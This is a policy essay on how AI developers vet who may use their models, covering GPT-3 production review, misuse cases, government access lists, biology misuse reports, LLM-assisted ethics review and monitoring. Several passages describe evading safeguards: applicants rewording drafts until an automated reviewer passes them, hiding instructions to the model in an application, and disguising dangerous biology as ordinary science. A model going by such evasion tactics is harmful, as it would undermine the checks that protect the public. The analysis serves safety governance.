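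UK Biobank had no such control over files that researchers had already downloaded. It allowed downloads for more than 4,000 projects between 2012 and 2024, and about 700 institutions whose contracts had ended had still not confirmed that they had deleted the data. The contract lets UK Biobank audit deletion, but an auditor can't easily prove that no copy remains. NIH has the same difficulty. When a supplier wrongly included 77 people in a dbGaP dataset, NIH had to ask 64 users to destroy their copies. The oversight committee points out another kind of copy, an AI model trained on participants' records that might later reproduce them.

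An AI developer that hosts its own model is in a better position. It can cut off one user as quickly as UK Biobank closed its platform, without disturbing anyone else, and the user has no copy of the model to keep. It loses this advantage if it lets users download the model. The developer also has to notice the misuse before it can cut off access, and UK Biobank's own monitoring missed all the listings.

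Answers a user has already received are as hard to take back as a downloaded dataset. If somebody needs a year of a model's help to build a weapon and the developer notices after three months, closing the account withholds three quarters of that help, but it withholds none if the person needed only one afternoon's answers.

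## AI developers' records of approved uses and misuse

OpenAI kept this power to cut users off when it launched GPT-3 as a commercial service in June 2020, by letting customers reach the model only through an API (a programming interface) on its own servers. In its launch post, OpenAI (2020) gave control over access as one of three reasons for not publishing GPT-3. For about two years, developers also needed OpenAI's approval before launching a product. The public record of these approvals is probably the fullest for any AI developer that approved uses in advance, although OpenAI never published the most important numbers.

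### Production review for GPT-3

During OpenAI's production review, staff asked whether the company supported the use, how open-ended and risky the product was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users would be. Open-endedness was a key factor. A tool that turns bullet points into a polite email constrains the model, whereas a website that returns text for any prompt lets strangers use it for almost anything. Developers could make an open-ended product safer by restricting who used it, limiting the length or topic of the text, filtering the text, or having a person check it.

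Suppose a developer had built a tool that drafts replies to hotel reviews. She could let up to five people, including colleagues, use it without approval. Packt's *Going live*, part of a handbook for GPT-3 developers, warns that if she exceeded that limit without approval, she could lose access immediately and perhaps permanently.

OpenAI asked applicants to fill in a pre-launch form with a description of no more than five lines, the lengths of the tool's inputs and outputs, the kinds of customers and the safeguards. Applicants also had to link to a short video of the tool handling several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or, in some cases, a refusal.

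The video let OpenAI watch the product work and see whether it did what the developer described. An ethics committee can rarely do this, because it reads about a study that doesn't exist yet. But the developer chose the inappropriate input herself, and could pick one that her tool handled well.

Some developers weren't sure how OpenAI decided which uses to approve. In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer called jkane asked to see applications that had succeeded. Another couldn't tell whether a use in a grey area would probably pass or almost certainly fail. He also pointed out that developers might be able to use one of the API's features to get round OpenAI's limits on summarising text. An applicant who intended to do so would not have mentioned it. An OpenAI employee replied that the review was mainly about safety, that the company wanted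 to help people get approved, and that it tried to explain refusals so that developers could amend their products.

The rules also kept changing. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists seven revisions between February 2021 and June 2022, including a clarification that tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts were not permitted. A developer who got approval in early 2021 could soon have had a product that nobody had reviewed under the new rules.

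On November 18, 2021, OpenAI ended the waitlist. Anyone in a supported country could then sign up and experiment immediately, but the company still had to approve products built on the model before they went live (OpenAI, 2021).

### Misuse that OpenAI didn't expect

By March 2022, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3. According to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had built its use-case guidelines and detection systems around the risks that it and outside researchers expected. These were mostly misleading political content and, for its programming model Codex, malicious software. The misuse it found was much more varied, and included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI hadn't anticipated some kinds of misuse and had expected others to be rarer.

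OpenAI limited how much text the model could produce at a time because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study of long-form writing then found that the limits had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk. Reviewers had been asking every applicant about output length, but they probably learned little from the answers about who would break the rules. The pilot involved a small number of customers, who may have been better behaved than the average user, so longer outputs might have caused more trouble among other users.

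A list of risky uses is a prediction, and it affects s, the rate at which reviewers detect the danger in a truthful declaration. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the dangers on their list and 10% of those that aren't. If half of the dangerous plans that applicants truthfully declare are on the list, s is 50%. In the earlier example with 10 dangerous applicants, review would then stop 1.8 of them, compared with 2.6 when s was 90%. The difference is modest only because the example assumes that most of those applicants lie.

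OpenAI's experience may have a more favourable explanation. The list may have deterred people who were planning the listed uses, or reviewers may have refused them. Most of the remaining misuse would then be of other kinds, even if OpenAI had worried about the right things. The retrospective doesn't describe the refused applications, so it is impossible to tell from it whether this happened. But OpenAI's detection systems also focused mainly on the expected risks, which should have made expected misuse easier to find, so the surprise is harder to dismiss.

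Lists also let a developer act quickly. OpenAI admits that it took longer to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. A list may predict misuse better in biology than it did for GPT-3, although a list of known weapons would still leave out new ones. Governments have studied known biological weapons for decades, whereas hardly anyone had experience of what millions of people would do with a text generator.

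### Approved products and borrowed access

AI Dungeon is the clearest documented case of people using a product OpenAI had approved in a way it would not have approved. In this text adventure game, made by the startup Latitude, players type what their character does and a language model writes what happens next. OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 and promoted the game in its marketing. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that OpenAI made most customers use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude. In April 2021, OpenAI found through a new monitoring system that some players were getting the game to write sexual stories about children.

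OpenAI had good reason to expect this. The game had launched in December 2019 on an earlier model, and players had reported online from its first months that it sometimes put children into sexual scenes. The game was also about as risky as a product could be by OpenAI's own test, because players could type anything. It is unclear whether Latitude went through the standard production review. Either way, the exemption seems to have been a worse mistake than reading a declared use carelessly would have been.

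Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit such stories only after the problem became known. If so, the players had not broken any specific OpenAI rule before then, though it's hard to imagine OpenAI approving this use if Latitude had declared it.

Latitude's fix also went badly. The company had little time and launched a crude filter that could react to a phrase like "8-year-old laptop", and it banned some players by mistake. Latitude also discovered that its own training data and OpenAI's underlying model both contained unsafe material. The game had therefore written offending passages that some players never asked for, and an auditor reading the logs could easily have blamed those players.

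Latitude ran the game it had described, and strangers misused it, so Latitude was not an unwitting, drifting or deceptive applicant in the usual sense. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with Philosopher AI, an app that answered questions using GPT-3. In October 2020, someone used the app to write posts for a Reddit account, which was exposed after just over a week. The Next Web (2020) reports that the app's developer confirmed the posts came from the app and said his bot detection seemed to be broken.

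Other people borrowed access from someone who already had it. Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, applied for the GPT-3 beta and filled in a questionnaire about his intended use, according to Neatorama's *When A Fake, AI-Generated Blog Becomes A Hit* (2020). He didn't wait for an answer. TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) reports that a PhD student with access ran Porr's queries for him, and Porr published the results as a blog under a pseudonym. The harm was slight, but Porr's answers to the questionnaire had no effect on his use of the model.

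Jason Rohrer built a service called Project December on a borrowed beta-testing credential and opened it to the public. Visitors could design their own chatbots, and one man used it to imitate his dead fiancée. OpenAI examined the service closely only when publicity brought in more users and Rohrer asked for more capacity. Futurism reports that OpenAI was concerned about people training racist or overtly sexual chatbots and set conditions, including an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused, and OpenAI began to cut off his access. Rohrer disagreed openly about monitoring, and a reviewer can resolve an open disagreement much more easily than a lie.

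### The end of routine review

OpenAI stopped requiring prior approval on October 25, 2022. Developers still had to submit the new App Registration form, but they could launch without waiting for a reply if they followed OpenAI's policies and sent an identifier for each end user. On November 9, OpenAI dropped the registration requirement too.

| Date | What a developer needed from OpenAI |
|---|---|
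| June 2020 | Acceptance into a private beta |
| By September 2020 | Acceptance into the beta, then approval of each product before launch |
| November 18, 2021 | Approval of each product before launch |
| October 25, 2022 | Registration of each product, with no wait |
| November 9, 2022 | Neither registration nor approval |

OpenAI said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring, which it believed would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction". A developer quoted this statement in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. In March 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* listed the removal of pre-launch review among changes that customers had wanted, and attributed the removal to improved automated monitoring.

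OpenAI published no comparison of the two methods, and it had a commercial reason to drop the slower one. Its claim is still plausible, because monitoring detected the misuse of AI Dungeon after OpenAI had given the game special treatment, and a reviewer with five lines of text and a video couldn't have known what players would type a year later. Some developers were relieved. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, one recalls long delays under the old system, while another worries that he could spend months on a product and then learn he had misunderstood the rules.

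Monitoring was also well suited to GPT-3's typical misuse, because closing a spammer's account after three days still prevents most of the spam. By 2026, developers thought their models could help with a weapon or a break-in. Monitoring is less suited to such misuse, because a single day's help could be enough to do harm.

### Customers approved by the government

In June 2026, the US government began deciding who could use some new AI models. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, describes a month of improvised decisions. President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Soon afterwards, the administration barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. On June 26, the government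 allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to the roughly 20 customers that the administration had approved.

OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that appointees were deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." The cybersecurity expert Alex Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those of other public models. The argument for the restriction is that officials had to act fast after Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws hackers could exploit. A government can list 20 known companies in days, but would need much longer to judge thousands of declared uses.

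In September, the standard for getting on such a list was still unclear. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that companies were eager to join the "trusted partner" programme, which gives them advanced models before the public, but were confused about how the administration chose its members. GPT-3 developers had complained about grey areas, but they had guidelines to read. If a standard is secret, dishonest applicants can't tailor their applications to it, but outsiders also can't check whether safety decided the outcome.

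A list of this sort vets who the customer is. Production review at OpenAI, especially after the waitlist ended, mostly vetted what the customer would do. The distinction affects which dangerous applicants a developer can stop. A check on identity works whether or not the applicant lies about the purpose, so long as the identity itself is hard to fake. If identity checks exclude a share i of dangerous applicants, and reviewers then read the declarations of the rest, the share stopped is

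i + (1 − i)(hs + (1 − h)r)

where h is the share who declare a dangerous use truthfully and r is the rate at which reviewers detect a false declaration. With the earlier values, the second bracket is 0.26. If i is 0.5, the two checks together stop 63% of dangerous applicants. This assumes that reading declarations works equally well on those who pass the identity check. It may well work worse, because the liars who remain belong to real institutions and can describe real projects.

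A list of 20 customers has a very high i because it excludes nearly everyone who would have used the model well. But the customers are organisations, and if each gave 500 employees access, 10,000 people would have the model, as many as applied in the earlier example, and the government would have vetted none of them individually.

Attackers can also exploit trust in someone else's identity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. One attacker claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies he was also extorting. This is a problem for cyber programmes that accept public credit for finding a vulnerability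 as evidence of good standing.

Developers have since combined the two kinds of vetting. OpenAI now offers GPT-5.6 Sol to defenders approved through its Daybreak programme, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Under the policy that took effect on November 20, 2026, OpenAI can grant exceptions to its usage rules case by case after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitment to comply. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. The policy also requires prior approval for services that let third parties reach OpenAI's models directly. This partly closes the route Porr took, at least where the go-between is a business that asks for permission.

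### Five biology cases

Anthropic's report also contains five cases in which scientists used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. All five involved people in regions where it doesn't offer its models, and they had hidden their location, their purpose or both.

| Work | Beneficial reading | Dangerous reading | Anthropic's automated safeguards |
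|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus | Vaccines and treatments | A more harmful virus | Blocked the grant application; later editing help got through |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Early warning of a pandemic strain | Making such a strain | Kept the stronger models from helping |
| How viruses of the smallpox family evade immunity | Weakening a virus | Strengthening one | Allowed a full grant application |
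| Designing molecules based on venoms | Painkillers and antidepressants | Paralysing agents | Mostly allowed |
| Redesigning toxins | New treatments | New toxic agents | Mostly allowed |

Anthropic says that the people involved were working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. Researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A researcher in that position who applied for approval couldn't give a true account of the project, even under close questioning.

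Nothing indicates that any of these people had applied to a trusted access programme and received approval. The cases are therefore evidence of concealment and of what a developer can detect from use, but not that use-case approval failed, because nobody had judged a declared use.

These cases suggest how such a review might have gone. The virologists who wanted to alter the mosquito-borne virus described their plan in a grant application, and an expert who read it would have seen the risk. Later documents from the same research described it in more reassuring terms. The pox application was explicitly about weakening a virus, so a truthful summary would have sounded safe. In the toxin case, the researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxin and viral proteins vague in official progress reports. A researcher who is vague with their funder would probably be vague with an AI developer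 too.

A check on identity would have been simpler. If it had worked, Anthropic would have refused all five because of where they were, whatever they planned to do, but it would also have refused many harmless scientists. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of adversary states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Users were sometimes more candid with the model than they would have been on a form. A person who wants help with a grant application has to supply the hypothesis, the experiments and often the name of the laboratory. Anthropic investigated the first case partly because the civilian authors planned to work at a military research institute. An applicant for access can leave out such details without losing anything. Users can also mislead a model, as the Zurich researchers did when they claimed that Reddit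 users had consented, but lying about the science itself would tend to make the model's help less useful.

Anthropic detected most of these cases late, and its remedy was limited. The bird flu researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, though Anthropic thinks the help was mainly clerical because the models were weak. The grant application on pox viruses took only about an hour. After Anthropic banned the accounts in the first case, the operator was back within days. The report also describes a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform kept working because it runs on the customer's own computers.

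Anthropic concludes that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. It argues that an automated filter can't determine a user's intent, so it must either block useful science or let some dangerous work through. This is a convincing criticism of filters used alone, but it doesn't establish that a reviewer could determine intent. The strongest parts of the proposal, checking accounts and institutions and retaining enough data to notice misuse, don't require judging intent. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such work is, and it sells the kind of access it recommends. It presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls, not that Claude is about to enable a biological attack.

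### Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry

In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including that Israel's defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

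Microsoft knew who its customer was, so better identity checks would not have helped. Yet in May 2025, after an earlier review, it said it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. In the later review, Microsoft relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and did not open the customer's files. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

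This departed from general terms of service. No public evidence shows that the ministry had declared a different use and received approval for it. OpenAI now requires its own review and approval for national security and intelligence uses, which would at least produce a specific declaration to compare with later conduct. Someone still has to make that comparison, though, and a developer that promises not to look at a customer's data may have to rely on news reports to learn of a breach.

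### Missing rates of approval, refusal and revocation

No AI developer appears to have published the share of declared uses that it approves, refuses or later revokes. OpenAI said that it reviewed all GPT-3 applications and approved only responsible ones for production, but it did not say how many it turned down. In March 2022 it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year, but the only figure for misuse in its retrospective was "hundreds" of actors. By comparison, NIH has published how many requests for genetic data it approved and a description of every known violation.

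The available figures allow only a very rough estimate of misuse. OpenAI had tens of thousands of developers by November 2021. If all the actors it had stopped by March 2022 were developers, they made up between 0.2% and 5% of the total. The real share could be lower, because some were probably end users of a developer's product, such as game players. The count also doesn't separate spammers from more dangerous actors, and it leaves out anyone OpenAI didn't detect.

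A refusal rate would be easy to publish but would reveal little about safety. In the earlier example, reviewers refuse about 500 of 9,990 benign applicants and 2.6 of the 10 dangerous ones, for a refusal rate of 5.02%. If they became four times better at detecting lies, they would stop 5 of the 10 dangerous applicants, but the refusal rate would rise only to 5.05%, and outsiders could not detect the improvement from that change.

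Revocations would be more informative if the developer explained each one, as NIH did. Suppose a developer approved 9,500 users and later revoked access for 40. If 30 of the 40 had declared their use truthfully but then changed it, the developer should monitor users more closely, whereas if 30 had lied about who they were, it should check identities more carefully. The developer would also have to report how many users it could monitor, because the revocation rate could halve without any gain in safety if half the customers kept no readable logs.

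## Evaluations of reforms: what improves review of declared plans

When OpenAI replaced its review of GPT-3 products with monitoring, it published no comparison of the two methods. Reformers of ethics review have measured more, but mostly how long review takes, what it costs and what researchers think of it. They have rarely tested whether a change makes reviewers better at finding danger. For AI access, it therefore helps to ask which kind of dangerous applicant each reform could stop.

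### One committee for many sites

The main American reform lets one committee review a study for all participating hospitals. In 2001, the National Cancer Institute set up a central board for its large trials. In 2018, NIH began to require a single committee for most of the multi-site studies it funds, and in 2020 the revised Common Rule extended the requirement.

In *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board*, Wagner and colleagues (2010) surveyed staff at sites that used the institute's central board and at sites that relied on their own. At sites using the central board, initial review was about 34 days faster, took research staff about six fewer hours and cost roughly $700 less. But the board cost about $161,000 a month to run, which exceeded the savings by about $55,000 a month. It would have saved more if hospitals had used it as intended.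 The sites that joined may have been better organised to begin with, which would exaggerate the gain in speed.

Wagner and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the reviews, because no standard definition of quality existed, so relying on one committee's opinion might still hide disagreement without making the decision more accurate. When 12 British committees reviewed the same trial in premature babies, nine approved it and three rejected it. If one of those committees, picked at random, had decided for all 12, the trial would have had a 75% chance of approval, and nobody would have learned that the committees disagreed.

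The objection is correct about accuracy. Suppose each committee has a one in three chance of approving a dangerous study planned for 43 clinics. If every clinic's committee decides separately, about 14 clinics run the study on average. If one committee decides for all of them, there is a one in three chance that all 43 run it and otherwise none do, so the average is still about 14.

For AI access, however, the average number of approvals matters less than whether a dangerous applicant gets any approval. In the earlier shopping example, a bad plan had about a 70% chance of being approved by at least one of three independent reviewers. With one binding decision, the chance would be 33%. A single decision would therefore help against unwitting applicants who shop around, although the American reformers mainly wanted to save time. It would do little about deceptive applicants, who already pass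 the first reviewer 90% of the time in that example.

AI developers have no common committee, so they would have to share refusals or agree to respect each other's. They could keep some of the benefit of disagreement by having two reviewers write down their concerns separately before discussing a case. The extra reading would take little time compared with the 109 staff hours per site that repeated approvals took in one observational study.

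### Review of harm to society

Under the Common Rule, committees are not supposed to count the long-range effects of applying new knowledge. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review was designed to consider those effects in AI research. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year. Researchers seeking funding from a large AI institute at the university had to submit a statement about their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain what they would do about those risks. At least two academics read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one from another, and the institute released no money until the process was complete.

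The panel reviewed 41 proposals that the institute already wanted to fund. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, or 39% of the total. It eventually supported all 41. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, whether the plan included a wide enough range of affected people, dual use, and who was represented in the data.

One small project studied noninvasive ways to sense stress at work. The researchers had foreseen that oppressive employers or governments might use the technology for surveillance, but they offered only a general promise to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The researchers' first reply explained how they would protect their own data, which didn't address what an employer might do with a commercial version. The panel accepted their final promise, which was to explain the privacy features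 and why they mattered in every paper from the project. Those explanations might influence other engineers, but they wouldn't stop an employer from using a version of the sensor without the privacy features.

Lead researchers on 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. Fifty-eight percent thought the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Even if the review influenced none of the 12 projects that didn't reply, the share would be about 38%, which is still high for a process that never refused anyone. But the survey had no baseline, and a few researchers said they had applied to the programme partly because it included ethics review. The survey also measured self-reported changes to plans, not whether those changes prevented harm. A researcher could truthfully report an influence after adding one safeguard that made no difference.

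This kind of review suits unwitting applicants, who have no reason to resist a warning. Bernstein and colleagues also found that the wording of the form mattered. In early statements, researchers tended to name a possible harm and then argue that it was unlikely. The organisers therefore began to require a strategy for reducing each risk and an explanation of how the research design would carry it out. An AI developer could similarly ask applicants, "How could a stranger misuse the results, and what in your plan makes that harder?" This is more useful than a question that applicants can answer by saying the risk is low, though a deceptive applicant could still answer it well.

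AI conferences have tried ethics review at the end of a project, when researchers submit a finished paper. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading conference, issued several conditional acceptances and one rejection on ethical grounds in 2021. ICLR, another conference, screened 190 papers with ethics flags in 2023. According to the same paper, earlier studies of these reviews covered single rounds and did not examine whether the reviews changed later research. Stanford's timing makes more sense for preventing harm, because a dangerous model may already exist by the time researchers submit a paper.

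### Language models as reviewers

A developer with 10,000 applications to review will be tempted to use a language model, which can read a protocol in minutes. Studies so far suggest that models are good at finding information in a document and at raising the usual concerns.

Finding what a document says is the easier task. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (2025), Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o summarise Japanese clinical research documents. Both models extracted the study design and the risks and benefits correctly in all ten runs. GPT-4o got the aims and background fully right in eight runs and GPT-4 in three. With detailed instructions, GPT-4o listed the same two benefits to participants in every run, both in the protocol, but with ordinary instructions it listed between three and eight. One person judged all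 the answers, and nobody compared them with a committee's judgement.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review*, a 2025 preprint, reports a similar test on the information sheets from six clinical trial applications. Three models answered 32 standard questions about whether each sheet met the Health Research Authority's standards. The most accurate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took about seven minutes and found the most departures from the guidance. Since 13 of 16 American boards once approved consent forms that lacked a required element, a fast check like this would be welcome, though it has little to do with whether an experiment is dangerous.

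Walsh and Mustafaraj (2025), in *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, came closer to testing judgement. They gave two trained ethicists a real proposal to collect YouTube and TikTok videos in which children promote beauty products. They also gave it to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five times each. The table shows some of the issues and how many reports raised them.

| Issue | Two ethicists | Ten model reports |
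|---|---|---|
| Privacy of individuals | 2 | 10 |
| Vulnerability of the children | 2 | 10 |
| Reasons for not obtaining consent | 1 | 10 |
| Rules of the platforms | 1 | 2 |
| Harm to the research team | 1 | 1 |
| Whether this counts as human subjects research | 1 | 0 |
| Conflicts of interest | 0 | 1 |

The two ethicists agreed on only three issues, and all ten model reports raised those three. The models were much less reliable on issues that a standard checklist might leave out. Only two of the ten reports mentioned the platforms' rules, which were the main problem in the Zurich experiment on Reddit. Every report listed six to nine issues, most often eight. Hey and colleagues suspect that this number depends more on how long a model's answers usually are than on the proposal. Both models are now well out of date, and current ones would probably notice more.

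Running a model many times is an easy way to find concerns that appear in only some of its reports. If each run independently has a 20% chance of mentioning the platforms' rules, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten runs will mention them. Using different models also helps. All five GPT-4o reports mentioned bias in the selection of subjects, and none of Claude's did. Someone then has to read a longer list of mostly ordinary concerns, but that is easier than thinking of a missing concern themselves.

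Models are less promising when they have to make the decision. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested several ways of using models to judge papers submitted to ICLR. The best reached a kappa of 0.112, barely better than chance. When the share of good papers was realistic, almost no method was more accurate than rejecting every paper. Judging a plan's danger is a different task, but the problem of rare cases is worse there, since dangerous applicants are probably much rarer than good papers.

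*Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* raises a more specific worry, that a model might misjudge how virulent or toxic a biological agent is. Fukataki and colleagues saw a small error of this type when a model shortened the drug name "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab". In an application about viruses, a missing suffix could make a dangerous strain look like a harmless one.

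Applicants can also tailor their plans to an automated reviewer. Automated matching of data requests already approves anyone who picks the right code. A model that reads prose is harder to satisfy, but an applicant with the same model, or a similar one, can test drafts on it privately until one passes. If the model flags a dangerous plan 90% of the time, and each rewording has an independent chance, the applicant has a 65% chance of finding at least one version that passes within ten drafts and a 90% chance within 22. A human committee that saw these attempts would grow suspicious long before then, but nobody else sees them. The applicant might also hide an instruction to the model in the file.

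A developer can limit this by keeping its instructions to the model secret and changing them often. Letting the model add concerns but never clear an application would be safer still, because an applicant who got past the model would only avoid one question from a human. Used this way, models should raise s, the detection of danger in a true declaration, but they could lower r, the detection of lies, if reviewers start to trust a report with no concerns.

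Ethics committees have also begun to deal with applicants' use of AI. *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* reports that one American health system's board now asks whether AI helped to write the protocol. The article also describes an older danger, in which the researcher leaves the ethics to the board and the board trusts the researcher. If one model drafts the protocol and another checks it, there may be nobody who has thought about it carefully.

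### Monitoring after approval

None of these changes addresses applicants who declare their plans truthfully but later drift from them. Catching that drift requires a check after approval. Some universities visit a sample of approved studies and compare the files with the protocol. Audits of trials show that such comparisons find many departures, but it is much less certain whether they prevent any.

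One difficulty is that audits can miss many users. If a developer audited a random tenth of its users every three months, a user who had drifted from their declared use would have a 34% chance of being audited within a year. The prospect of an audit might deter more people than the audits catch. To estimate this effect, a developer could tell a random half of its users to expect an audit, then audit equal numbers from both halves and compare how often the two groups departed from their declared uses.

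Automated safeguards can check every request, but false alarms then become the main drawback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) openly describes this problem. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, set to block almost all biology. When the classifier flagged something, a less capable model answered instead. This affected people who wanted to understand a lab result or learn some biology, as well as anyone planning a weapon. The company preferred this to delaying the whole model by weeks or months.

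Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out which harmless uses are allowed, consulted experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. This suggests that most of the original alarms were unnecessary by Anthropic's own standards. The company checked that the classifier still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research, but it published no figure for how many dangerous requests get through either version. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much the change reduced safety, if at all.

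The effect on human reviewers could be just as large. Suppose 9,500 approved users each send 100 requests a day, and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of those requests. That makes 9,500 false alarms a day, and reading them at two minutes each would occupy about 40 people full-time. An 85% reduction would bring that down to six people. Six reviewers given the work of 40 would presumably start to skim, as the committees that spent a minute or two on each study did.

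A classifier responds to what users ask for, regardless of what they declared, so it can work against users who drift from their plans or lie about them, as well as unwitting ones. It can't settle ambiguous cases. Scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers use this kind of ambiguity to make dangerous work look ordinary. After the revision, Fable 5 still passed requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. Anthropic offers professionals in these fields trusted access, including a Life Sciences Verification Program with more permissive safeguards, so a reviewer still has to decide whom to believe in the hardest cases.

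Monitoring also requires the developer to see, and usually to keep, what users write, which raises a serious privacy objection. A biotechnology company's requests may contain unpublished results, and a security firm's may describe unfixed weaknesses in a client's network. A store of such requests would be valuable to thieves, and a court or government might demand it. Some users would respond by moving to a model they can run privately, without monitoring. Fukataki and colleagues consider it inappropriate even to submit confidential protocols to cloud-based models for review.

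A developer can often monitor less intrusively. It can have software screen everything, keep only flagged exchanges for long, limit which staff can read them and delete the rest on a fixed schedule. Customers could also hold their own logs and open them to an auditor when something looks wrong, although a dishonest customer could alter them. Another argument is that people who want abilities withheld from the public can fairly be asked to accept more scrutiny than people who want help with an email. This is convincing for the riskiest abilities but much less so for routine work. Short retention can hide slow drift from the declared plan, which may be visible only over months. A developer that exempts a customer from retention should therefore probably grant that customer fewer dangerous abilities, since it gives up its best chance of noticing drift.

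### Tiers of access by risk

The remaining reform is to focus most of the scrutiny where the danger is greatest. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes this for AI systems trained on biological data to make predictions or designs. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, published the framework in January 2026. It sorts tools into four levels and sets looser conditions for using a tool on the developer's servers than for downloading it.

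| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use it on a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene therapy virus that evade immunity | Those users, if they have a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
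| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Those users, if a specific project requires it | Those users, if they have a reason |

Only people who want to download a level 4 tool need to show a specific project. For them, the suggested checks include grant documents, evidence of institutional oversight and a conversation with a colleague who knows the plans. Such an account is much harder to fake than a paragraph on a form, so these checks could raise r as well as s. For lower levels, the checks cover identity, affiliation and links to the scientific community.

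The case for server access has a firm factual basis. A person who has downloaded a complete model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't recall it. UK Biobank had the same problem with downloaded data. Carter and Butchello also draw on existing practice, especially among companies that make DNA to order. These companies check customers who order sequences resembling a pathogen or toxin, and often ask for a biosafety officer's signature, which the framework doesn't.

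The rest is mostly expert judgement. Carter and Butchello interviewed people involved in six cases of managed access, then another 15 people, and discussed a draft at an online workshop in September 2025. Nobody tested whether the four levels sort tools correctly or whether the checks at each level keep dangerous users out. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there are no established best practices for assigning risk levels and that many approaches to monitoring are underdeveloped. They suggest starting with simple measures, such as tracking the number and pattern of a user's requests, which would also intrude less on privacy than reading the requests.

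Much depends on how the developer sorts applicants by risk. Suppose it has 5,000 hours to review 10,000 applicants. It could spend half an hour on each, or it could spend five minutes on each of 9,000 applicants for lower-risk tools and four hours on each of 1,000 applicants for the riskiest, for a total of 4,750 hours. Assume that the long review detects 90% of dangerous applicants who declare their use truthfully and 40% of those who lie, while the short review detects 50% and 5%. If a fifth of dangerous applicants tell the truth, as before, the long review stops 50% of the dangerous applicants it covers and the short review stops 14%.

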